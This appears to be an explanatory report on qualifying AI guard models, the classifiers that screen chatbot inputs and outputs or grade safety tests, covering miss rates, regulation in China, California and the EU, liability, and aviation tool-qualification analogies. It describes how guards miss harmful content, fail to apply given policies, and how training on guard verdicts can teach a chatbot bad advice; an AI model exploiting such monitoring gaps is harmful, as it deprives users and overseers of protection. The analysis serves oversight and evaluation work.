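# Qualifying AI guard models for regulated use

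## What guard models do, and why their errors can hide defects

A guard model is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that checks whether content entering or leaving an AI system breaks a safety policy. The content may be a user's message, a chatbot's reply, an image, or an action that a software agent is about to take. Many guard models in use in 2026 are language models, but they return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with the name of the rule broken, rather than hold a conversation. Engineers use the looser term "guardrails" for the whole system of rules and filters around an AI product.

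Companies can download or rent a guard model instead of building their own. The company that uses the guard in its own service is the deployer, and it bears any legal duty that comes with the service. If the deployer relies on the guard to meet that duty, the guard's errors can hide defects in the service that it should expose. Harmful content that the guard passes as safe enters the deployer's records as safe, and the deployer, its auditors and its regulator all work from those records. Aviation, car making and nuclear inspection have long had rules for approving the tools they use for checking. Guard models have had less attention. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026), an account of a conference tutorial by Mozilla.ai, observes that guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models they govern.

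### Input guards and output guards

An input guard checks the user's message before the main model processes it. It can stop a jailbreak (an attempt to trick the model out of its safety training) and save the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the reply before the user sees it. It can catch a failure that no input guard could predict, where a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer. Some deployers use both, and a single guard model can do both jobs.

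According to the model card (the developer's description) that NVIDIA hosts for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, output filtering gives the main model a chance to answer a dangerous message well and blocks the reply only if the reply itself is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering cut safety violations more than output filtering did, but it made the whole system refuse more often. Output filtering can also delay replies, since the service may have to hold text back until the guard has checked it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, that gets around this by classifying the reply while the main model is still writing it.

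A deployer also has to check whether a guard's categories describe the user's messages or the model's responses. The definition of Llama Guard 4's "Suicide & Self-Harm" category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. A user who writes that they plan to die tonight is not encouraging anyone to self-harm, so a deployer with a duty to notice such users cannot tell from the category's name whether the guard will flag them.

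### Fixed categories, or a policy at run time

In the older way of building a guard model, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under some policy, and the developer trains a classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is not given the policy. It infers a boundary from the examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. Llama Guard 4 has 14 fixed categories, including defamation and child sexual exploitation. Qwen3Guard also has fixed categories, but it adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content that may be safe or unsafe depending on the context or on whose policy applies. The deployer must then decide whether "controversial" counts as a flag.

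Other guards take the policy as an input each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the deployer's written policy and the content, then returns a conclusion with its reasoning. In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a smaller guard that works the same way. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list of categories is correct, because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

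Shieldstral's workings are simple enough to set out. The deployer supplies some general instructions, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content. The guard computes one number for the answer "yes" (call it *y*) and one for "no" (*n*), and converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

The sample code in Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, flags anything that scores above 0.5, but the deployer can set another threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more safe content. The same model can therefore behave quite differently at two companies if they ask it different questions or set different thresholds.

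This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power. For self-harm, OpenAI's own services use both methods. A small, fast classifier flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. A run-time policy is also difficult for the deployer to write. Even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

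The two designs overlap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard that can use either standard categories or a custom policy. Llama Guard 4 applies Meta's categories by default, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaced them with the policy of the social network Bluesky. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as background but still uses its own categories.

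Evidence suggests that models often fail to apply the policy they receive. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, including three built for safety work. Each model judged prompts under a standard definition of unsafe content and then under an altered one. One altered definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sex unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for neutral information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, but following the altered definitions would have required changing more than 15%.

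When the researchers kept the altered definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often, so they had not simply misunderstood the definitions. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the models were falling back on a boundary they had learned in training. The altered definitions were deliberately odd, and a deployer with a conventional policy would probably encounter the problem less often. But a legal duty may not match an AI laboratory's idea of harm, and a deployer cannot assume that a guard applies a policy just because it has been given one.

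### Live screening and test grading

In live screening, a guard model blocks or flags content while a service is running. A miss is harmful content that the guard passes as safe. After a miss, the chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing alarming, and the harm falls on the person in that conversation.

In test grading, a guard model judges another model's answers in a safety test, and the result serves as evidence. A tester sends a large set of prompts to the model being tested, the guard marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the share marked unsafe is the tested model's result. Testers typically use either general-purpose language models or specialised guard models as graders, according to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026). The specialised models can be the same products that screen live traffic. For example, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark,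 tells technical users that they can test their systems offline with tools such as Llama Guard.

A miss in test grading causes no immediate harm, but it makes an unsafe model look safe, and whoever reads the result may then release that model to all its users. Misses are worse when they cluster in one subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A model could therefore pass a test on financial advice because the judge overlooked its bad answers. If a deployer uses the same guard model to grade tests and to screen the live service, the guard will tend to overlook the same problems in both, so the test may not reveal them.

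Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) designed the graders in *AILuminate* to keep misses down, because most models under test have had safety training and the few unsafe answers they give must be caught. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best combination of graders still passed roughly one in six hazardous answers as safe, although its designers had tuned it against that error. Jailbreaks produce strange answers, some of them in code or in the form of a story, so the figure does not apply to ordinary traffic.

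Graders can also err against the model under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared safety judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and found the judges little better than chance. The main distortion came from judges flagging harmless answers, which made attacks look more successful than they were.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful content that the guard flags as harmful, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Specificity is the share of safe content that the guard lets through, and a false alarm is safe content that it flags. Recall alone proves little, because a guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall and be useless.

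A hypothetical companion chatbot, which people talk to for company, receives 1,000,000 messages a day, and 1,000 of them express suicidal intent. An input guard with 95% recall and 99% specificity screens every message. It catches 950 of the 1,000 and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 messages, or 9,990.

| Messages per day | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
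| Express suicidal intent | 950 | 50 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Do not | 9,990 (false alarms) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the guard's 10,940 flags, 950 (about 9%) are correct. The guard is 99% specific, so it wrongly flags only 1% of safe messages. But safe messages outnumber suicidal ones by 999 to 1, so these false flags far outnumber the correct ones.

These figures are generous for a guard model. Llama Guard 4 had 69% recall on English text and flagged 11% of safe content when Meta tested it in-house as an output filter, according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts. Across seven other languages, it had 43% recall and flagged 3% of safe content. The English figures are averages over 13 categories and the others are averages over the seven languages, so a deployer concerned only with suicide-related content learns little from either. Error rates also vary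 with the material. In NVIDIA's tests, its Nemotron guard flagged 3%, 6% and 0.1% of three collections of image-based questions that the company assumed were entirely safe. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, points out that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models, which makes products even harder to compare.

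### Why false alarms get noticed and misses do not

Users or reviewers see every false alarm. For example, a user who asks about a novel in which a character dies gets a crisis message and complains. A reviewer opens the flag, sees the mistake and closes it. With 9,990 false alarms a day, the deployer will hear about the problem from its customers and staff within hours.

The 50 misses are among 989,060 messages that the guard has passed, and nobody has a reason to open any of them. A user who sent one of the missed messages does not know that a guard was supposed to flag it. Some misses will surface later, through a family's complaint or a news story, but most probably never will. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guards, treats recall as the critical measure because missed content carries the greater risk. A deployer cannot calculate recall from its ordinary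 records, because they show how many flags were right but not how many messages should have been flagged.

Researchers run into the same obstacle. When Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels, they gave the labellers only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged. One of the attacks they studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of which fail, and paying people to read the unflagged answers would have used up the budget. The decision was sensible, but it meant that the labellers never saw any harmful answers the judge had missed.

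A guard can also mark an answer "safe" without being able to verify it. The Mozilla.ai team wrote guard policies for answers to refugees and asylum seekers. Some of these policies depended on facts, such as whether a particular charity exists or whether a law is still in force. Pakzad reports that guards that could read only the text often approved answers they could not check. In a log, these approvals look the same as well-founded ones.

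This pushes deployers in the wrong direction. They receive complaints about false alarms every day, and the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. Complaints then fall and misses rise, but every metric the deployer sees improves because none of them measures misses.

### Qualification, certification and accreditation

Qualifying a tool means showing that, for a stated use, people can trust its outputs without checking each one by other means. The stated use matters because a guard that can be trusted on English messages from adults may not be trustworthy on Korean slang from teenagers, and a guard that works well enough as one filter among several may be a poor choice as the only grader of a safety test.

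Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product meets stated requirements. A certificate can be entirely accurate and still leave a deployer without a qualified tool, if the requirements behind it describe somebody else's traffic. Accreditation usually concerns the people doing the checking: an accreditation body recognises that a laboratory or a certifier is competent. (United Kingdom online safety law uses the word differently, for approval of a detection product itself.)

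For the companion chatbot, the guard's developer knows how it trained the guard but has never seen the chatbot's users. The deployer has the users' messages but may know little about the training, and it has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. The regulator usually starts with neither the messages nor the training data. What evidence about a guard model should a regulator require, and from whom, before it lets a company rely on the model?

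## Finding what the law requires of the guard model, and who answers for it

The evidence a regulator can ask for depends on the legal duty that the guard model helps to meet. Three kinds of rule create these duties. An outcome rule sets a result, such as a maximum share of harmful answers, and leaves the method to the company. A safeguard rule requires the company to have a protective measure, such as a filter or a crisis protocol, and usually sets no numerical standard for how well it must work. An approved-tool rule requires the company to use or sell only a tool that has passed an official assessment. A single law can contain more than one kind of rule, so the table sorts provisions rather than whole laws.

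| Provision | Kind | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025, model output | Outcome | At least 90% of sampled answers free of listed risks | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025, user input | Safeguard | Detection of harmful input by keywords, classification models or other means | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Safeguard | A published protocol on suicidal content | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
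| New York, Part 504 | Safeguard | A sanctions filter and a yearly statement of compliance | In effect since 2017 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1a) | Safeguard | "Reasonable and adequate" measures against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Approved tool | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Applies from January 2027 |
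| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Approved tool, in some cases | Conformity assessment before sale | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Outcome rules

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services that companies offer to the public in China. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended rather than compulsory, as "GB/T" indicates, but it supports the process by which AI services file and register with the state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its English translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are.

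The standard lists 31 risks, ranging from inciting subversion of the state to endangering someone's physical or mental health. The provider tests for them with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it updates every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks to do with "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and answers to at least 1,000 are also checked using keywords, classification models or similar tools. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

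A provider cannot reach the 90% mark by adding an output guard, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. An answer that a filter would have blocked still counts against the model. A guard can affect the result only if it is used to grade the model's answers.

For that role, the standard requires classification models to cover all 31 risks, but the paragraph on building them sets no minimum recall or specificity. A classifier that missed enough unsafe answers could let a failing model pass the automatic check. The model must also pass a human check, which limits the damage. Comparing the human and automatic verdicts on the same answers would reveal the classifier's misses, but the test method does not tell the assessor to do this. For training data, a human check must find at least 96% of the sample clean, whereas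 an automatic check must find at least 98%. The standard gives no reason for the difference, but the drafters may have expected automatic tools to miss some bad data.

United States sanctions law is a stricter kind of outcome rule. A bank that processes a payment to a sanctioned person can owe a civil penalty even if it had bought a good filter and did not know the person was sanctioned. The payment is still a violation, but the Treasury considers the quality of the bank's compliance programme when it sets the penalty, so evidence about the filter can reduce the amount.

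### Safeguard rules

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) would apply to the companion chatbot in the running example if it had users in the state. The law covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations, according to *SB 243* by Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd. It exempts several common kinds of chatbot, including some that perform only certain tasks. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content from reaching users, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). The protocol must also include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

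SB 243 does not itself require a guard model, but an operator with a million messages a day cannot make the referrals the law requires without software to pick out the right messages. That software needs to detect suicidal content in both the chatbot's and the user's messages, but a self-harm category like Llama Guard 4's may cover only the chatbot's messages.

The law sets no minimum recall. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, and must use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. That requirement at least gives the state grounds to ask how an operator knows its detection works. The referral count is much less useful, because it measures flags. If every flag led to a referral, the chatbot in the example would count 10,940 referrals a day, most of them false alarms, and the count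 would not include the 50 messages the guard missed.

A later bill would expand SB 243. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would change the threshold for the operator's duties to actual knowledge that a user is a minor and require operators to stop their chatbots from producing or exchanging sexually explicit material. These changes do not address how accurately an operator must detect suicidal users.

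*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Many image generators could produce such material without being designed to. Selling or launching one of these is banned only if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. Whether a generator can lawfully be sold can therefore depend on its filter.

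The preamble to the amendments lists prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A company would need test results to show this, although neither the preamble nor the article sets a maximum miss rate. The system's "provider" must have the safeguards. In the AI Act, this means the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A company that builds a chatbot around a guard it bought is usually the provider of the chatbot, even though it is the deployer of the guard.

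The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary code that the EU published in 2025, is even less specific. Its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, asks for safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. It gives filtering inputs and outputs as one example but sets no minimum recall for the filter. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the code identifies the stages at which developers have to disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A developer can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little. For a guard, it might report good average accuracy on a test it chose itself and leave out the recall for self-harm.

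According to the preamble to the European Union's July amendments, codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. This contradicts Martino Lena's further claim that signing the code creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Developers may still rely on an approved code when they explain how they comply.

Besides setting pass marks, China's standard requires providers to detect illegal or "unhealthy" input using keywords, classification models or other means, and to announce that users who repeatedly enter it may lose access. Providers must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. California and China therefore both expect some classification of users' messages, but a guard that is good at finding people who need help, as California requires, may be bad at finding people who misuse the service, as China requires.

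### Approved-tool rules

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act lets the regulator order some services to use accredited detection technology. The EU has no equivalent for chatbots, although the AI Act's definition of a "safety component" seems at first to provide one.

The definition covers a component "of a product or of an AI system" that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The July 2026 amendments explain that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. A guard that looks for suicidal messages seems to fit. The amendments exclude AI used solely for convenience, service efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The developer therefore could not avoid the definition merely by marketing the guard as a convenience.

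The AI Act's requirements on testing, documentation and conformity assessment apply only to high-risk systems, and a safety component is not automatically high-risk. Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* makes clear that a system must meet both. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives lifts, toys and vehicles as examples of products covered by such laws. An ordinary website chatbot is not one of these products, so its guard falls outside Article 6(1), even though the Act's definition of a safety component mentions components of AI systems.

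AI systems can also be high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists the relevant areas, and companionship is not one of them. The legal news service Mondaq summarises the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy.

The same guard could become high-risk if a company built the companion chatbot into a talking toy or sold it as a medical device for treating depression. If the toy or device needed third-party assessment, its guard could be a safety component of a regulated product. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts for this purpose, even if the law on toys or medical devices defines the term differently.

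Even then, an outside body might never examine the guard. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting its laws. The preamble to the July amendments confirms that manufacturers can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI. Partly because the standards were late, the amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

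The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closer to an approved-tool rule. From January 2027, an outside body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess any safety component that performs a safety function through machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A guard that checks a warehouse robot's planned movements, to stop the robot from hitting workers, could fall under this rule, but that would depend largely on the meaning of "self-evolving". Most guard models stay fixed after training until the developer releases an update, and a manufacturer could argue that such a model does not evolve by itself.

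The July amendments also exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the outside assessors will work mainly from the machinery law's existing safety requirements.

None of these EU, Chinese or Californian provisions requires the operator of an ordinary companion chatbot to buy an approved guard model. The operator can choose any product, but has to justify the choice if something goes wrong.

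### Who answers when a bought-in filter fails

Banks have long used software from vendors to meet legal duties, and New York holds the banks responsible for it. Part 504, a regulation from the state's Department of Financial Services, applies to banks that the state charters or licenses and to some other financial firms. They must run a filter that stops payments prohibited by US sanctions and a system that looks for suspicious transactions. A bank must test the filter before and after installing it, and check that the filter's matching logic and thresholds suit the bank's own risks. It must also have a process for selecting vendors.

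Each year, the bank's board or a senior officer must state that the whole programme complies, including any part that came from a vendor. This statement, often called a certification, is the bank's statement about itself, not an outside body's statement about a product. Because a named person has to sign it, that person has a reason to ask for the test results first. SB 243 does not require chatbot operators to sign such a statement.

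Banks, like chatbot operators, are tempted to make a filter less sensitive when false alarms pile up. The first draft of Part 504 would also have barred banks from using a shortage of staff to review alerts as a reason to change their programmes. The department dropped that ban from the final rule, which instead requires banks to document any part of the programme that needs material improvement and what they are doing about it. This is weaker, but inspectors can ask to see the document.

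Federal guidance on banks' use of vendors' models became less demanding in April 2026. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to obtain evidence from vendors about how the models were developed, validate the models independently and have a contingency plan for losing the vendor (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They were also supposed to review every model at least once a year. The new guidance drops the yearly review and does not explicitly require a contingency plan. It also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

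*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators, still treats validation of vendors' products as an important part of managing risk. A vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but under the guidance that is not a reason to skip validation. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring whether it remains accurate and fit for the bank's purpose. The bank or an outside party can do the validation. The guidance also says that models used to meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than other models.

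This approach would suit a chatbot operator, which can check a vendor's guard against human judgements of its own traffic even if the vendor keeps the training data secret. The guidance is a weak legal precedent, though, because it is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices.

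The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It would cover a traditional statistical classifier that screens payments, but probably not a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, even if a bank used both for the same job. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

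Whether the deployer can pass any of its loss on to the guard's vendor depends largely on their contract. A company that downloads an open-source guard may have little legal recourse, since open-source licences typically disclaim warranties and liability. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement in which a component's supplier sets out the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply. The European Union's July amendments added fines for breaching this duty. But the duty does not apply to suppliers that release tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A guard that only classifies content probably is not one. A manufacturer that put an open-source guard into a high-risk product might therefore have no right to see the developer's test results.

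An injured user is not bound by how the companies divide blame among themselves. According to the technology news site TechInformed, SB 243 gives users a limited right to sue if they can show that an operator's failure to comply injured them. A single missed message might not be enough, because the law requires a protocol rather than perfect detection. The user would have a stronger case if the operator had never checked whether its guard could detect suicidal messages.

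California also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in civil suits that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) mentions. An operator can still argue that the vendor shares the fault or that the guard's miss did not cause the injury.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A guard model's vendor could therefore have to compensate a user with whom it has no contract.

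It makes sense for responsibility to follow control. The vendor controls the training data, the model and its updates, and should answer for false statements about them. The deployer chooses the policy wording, the threshold, the languages to serve and what happens after a flag. Both companies may contribute to a miss, for example when the vendor tests only in English and the deployer uses the guard in Korean without checking that it works. In such a case, the regulator and the user should be able to hold the deployer responsible, because it decided to rely on the guard. The deployer can then seek a contribution from the vendor.

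### Should a certified guard protect the deployer from liability?

Some companies would like more certainty than this. A law could exempt deployers from liability for a guard's misses, or reduce their penalties, if they used a guard that an approved body had certified.

The history of online moderation is a good argument for this. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards with software and human moderators. An earlier decision had favoured CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what it carried. Together, the two decisions made it legally safer not to screen at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post and for removing objectionable material in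 good faith.

Guard models can create a similar incentive. A deployer with a guard keeps a log of flags, and a plaintiff can point to any flag the deployer ignored. If the deployer also pays people to read a sample of passed messages and estimate how many the guard should have flagged, that estimate may become evidence that the deployer knew about the problem. A competitor that never checked has no such estimate. Legal protection could remove this disadvantage. It could also help small deployers, which cannot afford to test for rare harms, by letting them rely on tests the vendor has paid for once. It would also give vendors a commercial reason to seek certification.

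In the United States, the SAFETY Act of 2002 does something like this for anti-terrorism technologies that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. It caps the seller's liability, and injured people generally cannot sue the seller's customers if the technology fails. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed some protection in civil suits for AI developers that a state-approved private body had certified. It did not address companies that buy guard models.

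The main argument against protection is that a certificate may not cover the failure that caused the harm. A certifier tests one version of the guard with particular settings and content. The deployer may then raise the threshold, rewrite the policy or serve a different population. If the certificate still protected the deployer, the law would excuse errors that the certifier had never looked for. A legislature could limit the protection to the tested version and settings, but it would still need some assurance that the test content resembled the deployer's traffic.

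Legal protection could also make misses even harder to discover, because a lawsuit is one way an outsider can force a company to search its records. An immune deployer would have less reason to look, and the injured user would bear the loss. If the law favoured a few certified products, many services might also adopt the same guard and miss the same messages.

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The same approach would work for guard models. A deployer could cite a certificate in its defence, and the plaintiff could respond that the guard's settings differed from those certified or that the deployer had ignored warnings.

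The case for protecting deployers that measure their misses is stronger than for those that merely buy a certified guard. A law could bar plaintiffs from using a deployer's own estimate of its misses to prove negligence, provided that the deployer had sent the estimate to the regulator and acted on it. Plaintiffs would lose some useful evidence, but without the protection many deployers might never produce it, because measuring their misses could expose them to liability.

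## Deciding whether the tool needs qualification, and how strict it must be

A deployer that may have to defend its choice of guard model needs to know how much evidence is enough. In aviation, that depends on what work the tool allows people to stop doing. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, determines when a company must qualify a software tool and how strictly. Its companion, DO-330, sets out the work that qualification involves. Both date from 2011, before language models were used as checking tools.

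The qualification rules cover tools that engineers use to develop and test a product, so they suit a guard model that grades safety tests. A guard that screens live traffic is part of the running service, and equivalent software in aviation would be treated as part of the aircraft rather than as a tool.

### The aviation test

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) test, a tool needs qualification if the answer to all three of these questions is yes. Can the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one? Will its output go unverified? Does it eliminate, reduce or automate a step that the standard requires? *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) reproduces the questions, which the FAA wrote for the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B. The test in DO-178C is essentially the same.

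A compiler, which turns engineers' code into the program that the aircraft runs, can certainly insert an error. Aerospace projects typically leave it unqualified because they test the finished program anyway, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). (The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, and its papers are not official guidance.)

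Verifying the output is harder when the tool's job is to find errors. For such tools, the Forum for Aeronautical Software requires the independent check to also confirm the activity that the tool replaces. Suppose a program that checks code reports 12 violations, and an engineer confirms that all 12 are real. That doesn't show whether the program missed any others. Similarly, a person who reviews only the answers that a guard flagged has not verified its output, because nobody has checked the answers it passed.

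A deployer can therefore avoid qualification by having people read every answer, but then the guard saves little labour. Kornecki describes the same trade-off for tools that generate code, where companies had no incentive to qualify a tool if checking its output cost much less. For a safety test with many thousands of answers, qualifying the guard may well be cheaper.

### Three criteria and five levels

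If a tool needs qualification, DO-178C classifies it by the damage it could do and by how the company uses its results. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could therefore introduce an error, such as a program that generates code from diagrams. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error, such as a program that checks code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 covers a tool that carries the same risk as one under Criterion 3, but the company also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing other work that the tool does not do itself. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the example of a company that tests a design model and then does less checking of the code that a qualified generator produces from it.

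The criterion and the software's level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor.

| What the tool can do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, and its result replaces other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
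| Only miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool must meet only 14. TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool, so a company can qualify a purchased product as a black box. TQL-4 is harder to meet without the developer's help. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the tool's documents must describe everything it does and give some detail of its architecture, and that somebody must verify that the tool matches the description.

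It makes sense to treat tools that can only miss errors more lightly, because a miss causes harm only if someone has already made an error and the other checks also fail to catch it. A tool that inserts errors can damage software that was sound. By design, DO-178C requires several overlapping checks, which Pothon calls filters, so another check may still catch an error the tool missed. If the company removes another filter because of the tool's result, fewer checks remain to catch what the tool misses, so the tool has to be more trustworthy. At levels C and D, the standard allows that extra risk and keeps the tool at TQL-5.

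A guard that grades a chatbot's answers would normally fall under criterion 3. Criterion 2 would apply if the deployer also paid people to try to provoke unsafe replies, then cancelled that testing because the guard's results looked good. The guard would not have done the testers' work.

The same guard could even come close to criterion 1 if its verdicts were used to train the chatbot, because they would then shape the product. Some developers train a chatbot by rewarding the answers that a classifier passes. If the guard keeps passing a certain kind of bad advice, this training may teach the chatbot to give more of it.

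### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, relies on two judgements. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could not. Tool error detection is the likelihood that people or later steps would prevent or catch the tool's own errors, from TD1 (high confidence) to TD3 (low or none). The pair gives a tool confidence level (TCL), as LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a paper by another vendor of testing tools, shows:

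| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 is the least demanding level and needs no qualification, whereas in aviation the lowest number marks the most demanding level. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods. The company can rely on past use of the tool, evaluate how the developer built it, validate it by testing, or choose a tool built under a safety standard.

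The preferred method depends on the risk class of the car's function, from A to D. For a TCL2 tool, the standard highly recommends past use or an evaluation of the developer's process in classes A to C, and validation or development under a safety standard in class D. For a TCL3 tool, that change comes at class C. The table in LDRA's paper lists the other methods as recommended for a TCL2 tool in class D, although LDRA, which sells validation kits, claims that there is no alternative to validation.

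IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems from which ISO 26262 derives, divides offline tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, has no effect on the program that runs. A T2 tool cannot put an error into the program but could miss one. A T3 tool produces output that contributes to the program. For T2 and T3, the company must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool's failures could affect the software, then take "appropriate mitigation measures". LDRA points out that the standard does not specify these measures.

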